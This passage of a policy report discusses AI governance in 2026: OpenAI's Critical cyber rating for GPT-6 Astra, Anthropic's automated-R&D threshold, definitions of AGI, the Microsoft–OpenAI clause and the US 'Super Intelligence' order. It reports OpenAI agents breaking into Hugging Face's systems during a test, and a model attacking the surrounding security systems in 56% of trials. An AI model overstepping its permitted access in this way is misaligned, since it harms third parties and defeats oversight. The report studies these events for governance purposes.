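OpenAI's reading makes sense as a matter of design, because a model that can't work alone for long has little opportunity to sabotage anything. The company's handling of uncertainty is harder to accept. It assumed the model was High for cybersecurity when it couldn't tell, but when it couldn't measure autonomy properly, it assumed the model had too little to matter and so avoided the extra safeguards. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

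### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Companies have also put their own models in stricter categories. Before OpenAI placed Astra in one, outsiders argued that another of its models already belonged in one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Calvin and Johnston said that the unreleased model involved seemed to fit the definition of Critical. If so, OpenAI was obliged to apply the stronger safeguards while it was developing the model, before the break-in.

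Whether the model met the definition depends on how the definition is read. One successful break-in isn't proof that a model can defeat "many" hardened systems, and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened critical system. But the other way to qualify requires only new strategies against hardened targets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards tied to a capability level depend on how accurately the company estimates that capability.

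Two weeks after those criticisms, OpenAI took the more cautious course with Astra. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. It therefore paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. The new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

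On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it released the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. A Critical rating therefore requires safeguards, and the company itself judges whether they are sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick the model, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software also screens for misuse, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

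OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests itself in a simulated environment and cautions that the figures describe behaviour under those conditions, not in normal use.

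Astra also led OpenAI to announce on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and required a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This makes a missed classification less dangerous, because a model wrongly rated High will still face a review before staff can use it.

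### A threshold met on expectations

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic faced a decision about its research threshold. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is met if the company observes "or expects" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

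The main outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff examined internal data and estimated progress with an internal version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a central estimate of roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and says that AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

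| Date in 2026 | Source | Has AI doubled the rate of progress? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | The private version of that report | Best estimate just under 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus, first amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About 2, with wide uncertainty |
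| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share prospectus, second amendment | The threshold is met, on expected progress |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the August report. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that a leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than Anthropic's "less than two". Anthropic's wording was literally accurate, and its researchers thought their own estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the threshold is exactly 2 and the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so reporting only whether the best guess is above or below the threshold leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated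 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two entries in the table can both be true, despite appearing contradictory, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The declaration was possible only because the threshold counts expected progress. If it had counted only observed progress, Anthropic could have waited for better measurements, and by then AI might have sped up the research still further. Four days before the declaration, Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy that progress had already crossed the threshold.

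It is hard to tell how much of this was caution. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to err on the side of disclosure. The declaration also brought lighter obligations than it would have under a stricter policy. Version 3.4 commits the company to ambitious security projects, logs of all important AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic had already begun some of this work. The policy does not require it to stop training, and lists security against the world's most capable spies as a measure for the whole industry.

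Outside review has done more than any other part of the arrangement to correct Anthropic's own account, though Anthropic sets some of the limits on that review. After METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report, Anthropic agreed to revise the public version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not.

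For the November assessment, METR had far more access, but Anthropic could redact what METR published and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up their own work, which is a real danger if acceleration is the concern. METR could still share its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Outsiders therefore know METR's verdict on the threshold but can't check the reasoning behind it.

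## Definitions of AGI, and whether changing them could weaken oversight

Each capability level in company policies describes a particular danger, such as automated cyberattacks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes a general standard of ability, roughly that of a human mind, and researchers disagree about how to measure it. But OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the term into a contract, and in September 2026 OpenAI's president said that one of its models had reached AGI. Changing the definition can remove a system from oversight only if some of that oversight depends on the term.

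### Four ways to measure general intelligence

According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI first meant a machine that could do any task a person can, including physical ones such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robots lagged behind software, most researchers narrowed the definition to tasks that people do at a computer. More recently, some have counted only the "economically valuable" ones.

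OpenAI's 2018 charter belongs to this last group. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by wages or by jobs. A system that outperforms people in occupations that account for 60% of all wages but 30% of workers would be AGI by the first measure but not by the second. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that the charter doesn't settle how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may have or what it may cost.

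Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades systems on depth (how well they perform compared with people) and breadth (the range of tasks they can handle). A chess program can be superhuman in depth but have almost no breadth. DeepMind's researchers placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI" and thought the next level, "Competent AGI", came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They grade autonomy separately, so a system can reach a given level without acting on its own.

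*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and only a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience.

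The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns something new. A system that had memorised every textbook could pass most exams and still do badly by this standard. ARC Prize, which runs the series of tests that Chollet began in 2019, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

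### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that readers could decide for themselves whether the model was AGI, and added, "I think we're there." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that OpenAI defines AGI here as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a much looser definition than the one in its charter. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI did not officially declare Astra to be AGI.

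Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI "has arrived". According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such declaration of the year, and the first cited the popularity of AI agents. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come.

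A week after the release, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The results in this table come from that comparison, except the figure for GPT-5.

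| What the definition measures | Relevant results | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, two tests of practical computer tasks | Not shown |
| Depth and breadth (Google DeepMind) | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | Unclear, because DeepMind did not fix a set of tests |
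| Human cognitive abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57%; Astra's listed results don't cover all ten abilities | Unknown |
| Learning new skills (Chollet) | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize doesn't claim so |

The percentages in the first row don't show how a person would have done, and nobody knows how to convert them into a share of all paid work. Bauschard, who writes about education, thinks the public evidence falls short of the charter's standard and calls Astra "proto-AGI".

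Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from two ways ARC Prize connected the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7% with it. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this setup, at a lower cost.

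Both scores are legitimate. According to ARC Prize, the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize said before the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra did not do.

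Computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*) that the test covers only one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

The comparison also raises the question of what counts as one system. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra then wrote it in a form a computer could check. AGI Society cautions against crediting Astra with abilities that belong to several systems. A regulator would face the same difficulty when a company's models work together, as the European Commission expects AI agents to do.

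### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its new investor. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) observes that a contract like this needs something more concrete than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

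In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted a more concrete definition in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a poor definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and a brilliant system that nobody paid for would not have counted. The definition made more sense as a contract term, because an accountant could check it and OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights early by announcing a breakthrough.

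Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued the company, wanted a much lower threshold for AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Musk claimed in the lawsuit that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. On that view, a licence limited to pre-AGI technology would not have covered them.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

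On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for judging whether it had been reached. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that no longer depended on AGI.

| Commercial right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, lasting through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
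| OpenAI's sale of model access to software developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the phrase about technology progress as ending the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones cautions that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has a role.

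The clause governed money and access to technology. None of the announced terms required OpenAI to test an AGI, delay its release or tell a government about it. The nearest thing in the October 2025 announcement was a promise of "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. The 2019 arrangement had some bearing on safety, since it would have left OpenAI, and not Microsoft, in control of the most powerful systems. But the companies had largely given that up in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's rights past AGI.

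Brockman's remark came four months after the clause ended. Under the October 2025 terms, the panel would have reviewed a formal declaration of AGI from OpenAI, and its confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. If those terms had still applied, Brockman, as OpenAI's president, might have spoken more carefully, or Microsoft might have contested his statement.

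### An argument in four premises

The worry that redefining AGI could weaken oversight rests on four premises:

1. Laws or binding promises impose duties on systems because they are AGI.
2. People with a stake in the result can change what counts as AGI.
3. When they do, the duties cover fewer systems, although the systems are as risky as before.
4. No other rule covers the systems that drop out.

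A change of definition weakens oversight if all four are true, but the argument fails if any one is false. For example, a system that escapes a duty tied to AGI is still overseen as strictly as before if an equally strict rule based on a compute threshold covers it.

### No major AI law depends on the word

The EU's AI Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws use training compute as a trigger for oversight, and the state laws also use revenue. None of them uses AGI as a trigger, and neither do company policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie their extra safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities.

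OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities because it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Brockman's claim about AGI triggered no restrictions or oversight. Constantin reports that the US government review Brockman mentioned was voluntary and explicitly not a form of approval, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

The premise about duties is false at present, but the term "AGI" can still influence policy indirectly. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it. A legislature that expects AGI in 2040 may not hurry to pass a law, regardless of what today's systems can do.

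### Who writes the definition

Good evidence shows that interested parties can change the meaning of AGI. OpenAI has used its charter's definition, a profit figure and the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Musk and Huang each favoured a definition that suited their own interests.

Aguilera Briones offers a framework called DAF-AGI for examining such cases. It rates each definition on five criteria, such as whether independent evaluators could apply it and whether its meaning stays stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it.

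| Definition | Who wrote it | Who certifies a result | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A company with money at stake | Nobody assigned | OpenAI, by an undisclosed process |
| *Levels of AGI* | Google DeepMind, also a developer | Nobody beyond its own researchers | Google DeepMind |
| Human cognitive abilities | 33 authors from many institutions | The authors | Psychologists for the theory, the authors for the AI version |
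| ARC-AGI | A non-profit prize programme | Open competition | The benchmark's authors |

The charter does poorly on both parts. It gets only partial marks on each of the five points and has no outside check. Aguilera Briones does not conclude from this that the charter is false or that OpenAI wrote it in bad faith. The paper argues that an economic definition suits a company because the company can say AGI is far off when it wants to avoid regulation and close when it wants to raise money.

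One scholar chose the definitions, designed the method and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The paper lists this as a limitation. The audit is more reliable than the ratings because most of its entries are facts that anyone can look up.

### Would a change reduce coverage?

If a law did apply to AGI, a narrower definition would mean it covered fewer systems, much as the higher bank threshold reduced coverage. But in September 2026 Brockman and Huang were widening the category by claiming that an existing model, Astra, already belonged in it. Under an AGI law, a claim like theirs would have brought Astra under the law's duties sooner.

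Claiming AGI early might also increase scrutiny, even if no law requires it. Six days after Brockman's remark, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI wanted the industry to slow down. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wanted rules on testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release. ABC News then published *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) on 11 September.

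The timing doesn't show that the AGI claim caused any of this. The senators were asking about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The rules OpenAI requested would also depend on a model's capabilities, not on whether it is AGI.

A system can also pose a high risk long before it counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run complex attacks on power grids or banks. Either could arrive before AGI. A model with no long-term memory might score well below 100% on their AGI scale and still be able to hack a bank. Even an honest, stable definition of AGI would therefore miss some of the most dangerous systems, and this is a bigger problem for an AGI-based law than attempts to shift the definition.

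### Rules that would still apply

The premise that no other rule covers the system does not hold for Astra. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but the number of chips allows a rough estimate. If each of 100,000 chips performs 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 12 days. Training a frontier model usually takes much longer than that, so Astra is very probably above both.

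Changing the definition of AGI could weaken oversight of a smaller system. A developer might distil Astra into a model that took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, below both thresholds, and the model might keep much of Astra's skill. If a law on AGI were the only one that might cover this model, its oversight would depend heavily on how that law defined AGI. Oversight of every frontier model would also depend on the definition if a legislature replaced compute thresholds with a single duty "at AGI".

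### OpenAI and the EU's high-risk class

The closest real case to the four-premise argument concerned the term "high-risk". In 2022, EU lawmakers were considering whether to classify general-purpose AI systems as high-risk under the AI Act, which would have subjected them to its strictest requirements for permitted systems. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing against this. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made the lobbying public the following June. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes the paper's central claim, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and notes that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI providers. They wanted the heaviest requirements to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose.

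PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports OpenAI's reply that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that the company supported their goal of safe AI.

The companies' argument for regulating AI by use has some merit. GPT-3 could write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the rejection could deprive someone of a livelihood. The FDA sorts medical software by use for similar reasons. However, the companies' approach would make a small firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 responsible for flaws in a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

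The draft that EU legislators approved in 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave "foundation models" their own category with lighter duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* reports that OpenAI had encouraged this category and concludes that the lobbying succeeded. The outcome matched OpenAI's request, but larger companies had asked for much the same thing, so OpenAI's own influence is hard to judge.

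Companies with a stake in the outcome had argued for a narrower high-risk category, and it came to cover less, though the models themselves had not changed. The models still fell under the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, while the high-risk requirements for uses such as hiring have been delayed until December 2027. The general-purpose duties are lighter, so OpenAI did gain from the change, but its models were still regulated.

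### A law that applies "at AGI"

Suppose a law required outside testing before a company released an AGI. Someone would have to decide which models count as AGI.

If the developer decides whether its model counts as AGI, OpenAI could apply its charter to Astra, reasonably conclude that nobody has shown the model to outperform people at most valuable work, and have no obligations under this law. Brockman might also have kept quiet about AGI. The law would give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI late, whereas the Microsoft contract gave it commercial reasons to declare early, because a declaration could free it from payments and exclusive deals. Requiring the company to write down its reasons, as the EU does for exempted high-risk systems, would at least give an inspector something to check.

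An expert panel would be more independent, but the October 2025 contract is a poor model for one. That panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, which protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but would not protect the public if a company never made one. A public panel would need the power to open a case itself and to see unreleased models. It would also need a shared definition, because four experts each using a different definition from the table of Astra's results could disagree without any of them making a mistake. The company might also release a newer model before the panel decided.

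A published test removes some of that discretion. Suppose the law covers any model that scores 85% or more on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, which would bring it under the law, but only 62.7% in the standard setup, which would not. Even in the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed it. The law would therefore have to specify the setup. For a safety law, the sensible choice is the highest score anyone can obtain, because a user who wants to do harm will also look for the setup that works best.

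Whoever sets the weights in a test can also change its result. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

A system's total score is a weighted average of its scores for ten abilities, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, a system that gets no marks for long-term memory storage and full marks for everything else scores 9 × 0.1, or 90%. If the test's owners double the weight of memory storage to 0.2 and divide the remaining 0.8 among the other nine abilities, the same system scores 80%. If the law's threshold is 85%, the new weights remove the system from its scope. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and recommend reporting all ten results alongside the total.

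A developer could also design a model to fall outside the definition. If a model scores 88%, including 6 points for long-term memory, switching off its memory feature would lower the score to 82%. The model would be less useful as an assistant, but no worse at finding flaws in software.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues against using a single score to trigger oversight and proposes tiers based on both the breadth and the stability of a system's abilities. In its illustrative lowest tier, a system that scores above 60% for breadth and above 0.75 on a stability index would require quarterly assessments and published reports on its training data. Requiring both scores would make the category harder to manipulate through one number. However, it would also exclude capable but erratic models, even though erratic behaviour does not justify less oversight.

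Of the three judges, a public panel that uses published tests and can open its own cases would be the hardest for a company to influence. But it would still be testing whether a model is AGI, when it should be testing whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI used hacking tests to identify the danger in Astra without anyone settling whether the model was AGI, and a law could require such tests directly.

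### Should people stop using the term?

Some of the people who popularised the term "AGI" have become less attached to it. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's chief executive has publicly questioned its usefulness, while the company still raises money on the promise of building AGI.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for dropping the term "AGI". In Toner's account, it always referred to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. That did little harm while all of them were far off, because the word still clearly pointed towards systems much more general than a spam filter. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, people made serious claims that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

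Toner would name specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This is good advice for lawmakers because it is clear why each milestone would be worrying. Anthropic's policy already uses a milestone similar to fully automated AI research.

Dropping the term "AGI" would make it harder for citizens to hold companies to goals they announced using it, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* pointed out. OpenAI's mission, for example, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A sensible compromise is to keep quoting the term when holding companies to what they said, but leave it out of new laws.

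Toner suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, a term that is also vague but describes something still distant enough to indicate a direction. The US executive branch has since begun using that word for all AI.

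## "Superintelligence" in US orders and bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's term covers almost all AI, including spam filters. Six days earlier, two members of Congress had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, using the term for AI that is still hypothetical.

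### The same technology under a new name

The order applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are until an agency, the president or Congress changes them.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a law Congress had already passed, calls artificial intelligence. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, is a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under the definition, such systems perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models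 to work out options.

The order redefines a category by renaming it, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it called its cash shortfall "operational". The bank's new label helped it avoid a consequence that came with the old one. The order's new label doesn't, because it has the same definition as the old one, which the laws still use. The next president could also revoke the order in a day.

The White House says it changed the name mainly because the most advanced systems now go well beyond imitating particular human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In a fact sheet, it also objects that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

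That is a reasonable complaint about the word "artificial". But the White House justifies the name by what the most advanced systems can do, then applies it to every system that meets a broad statutory test, including programs that have barely changed in twenty years.

The choice of name also rested on little evidence. Trump asked followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation. The copy that Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The signatures show that the industry went along with the name, but not that it asked for it.

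### The definition due in November

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a federal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, but in early December it was not publicly clear whether he had delivered a draft.

The content of that draft matters more than the name. If it changes only the term and keeps the present definition, the same systems stay covered. If it limits the term to the most capable systems, in keeping with the White House's reasons, ordinary AI could drop out of laws that rely on the present definition. Wiley expects the changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise AI research and the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology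 (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards.

These laws mostly determine what the government may study, fund and write standards for, so a narrower definition would affect research and standards first, and companies only indirectly. For example, NIST might lose its clearest authority to write guidance on testing hiring software, which would leave employers and state legislators with less to draw on.

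Wiley looks for clues to the new definition in a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios stressed economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. His remarks suggest that the definition will be written to promote the technology, but a speech about diplomacy is weak evidence of how anyone will draft a statute.

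### Who uses the new term

Most agencies have complied, but unevenly. Pax Silica is a State Department programme to secure the supply chain for AI. Giella found that the department's web page describes it as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects its Office of Science listed have "AI" in their names. Some of these names would be awkward to change because the letters are part of an acronym. NIST has posted a notice that it is updating its communications.

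Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) reports that on 8 October Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", while the White House itself was still using the term. Trump (2026) complained in a 28 November post that Fox News and the Wall Street Journal never use the new name.

The same day, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term mandatory. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) points out that the SEC regulates stock and bond markets and has little or no power over broadcasters. The SEC does oversee what companies tell investors, so company filings are the more plausible target. Such a rule could mislead investors, who might read a firm's statement that it "sells Super Intelligence" in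 the research sense of the term.

On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-10-26, which tells state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever terminology the federal government uses. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the order, with some mockery of the White House, alongside new AI laws, one of which bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Trump's order could not have changed the wording of such laws, so N-10-26 mainly keeps the terminology in the state's forms and guidance consistent with its statutes.

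Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote on X in early December that Congress would not adopt the term from next year either. Lieu made an exception for a frontier large language model that is "close to, or has reached" superintelligence. A single member can't bind Congress, but if adopted, the exception would turn the label back into a capability category. The wording would need work before it went into a law, because "close to" has no fixed meaning and a system other than a language model could be superintelligent too.

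The same technology now has two official names, so a company that searches federal guidance for "artificial intelligence" may miss a document that concerns it. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and firms' own compliance programmes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes a similar difficulty for the people who run those programmes, but notes that legal definitions are unchanged for now.

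Readers can only roughly tell the two meanings apart by spelling. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. The difference disappears in speech and in the abbreviation "SI", and some press coverage of the order already uses the one-word spelling.

Even the White House doesn't use the order's definition of superintelligence (SI) to decide which companies to check. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Under the order's definition, this requirement would also apply to companies that make spam filters.

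### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. The bill would treat three groups of systems differently, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Group | How Roll Call describes it | What the bill would do |
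|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Exceeds human cognition across domains, or is capable of destroying humanity | Ban it |
| Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Can "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions | Ban them |
| Advanced AI | The most advanced development, but not all AI systems | Pause it until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules |

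Under those rules, firms would have to submit their plans to the new department before beginning development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of scientific and technical advisers would support the department. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Sanders argued that it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their leaders admit they are losing control. In response to companies that prefer voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, Casar said that no other industry works that way. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously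 but called for "a more measured approach".

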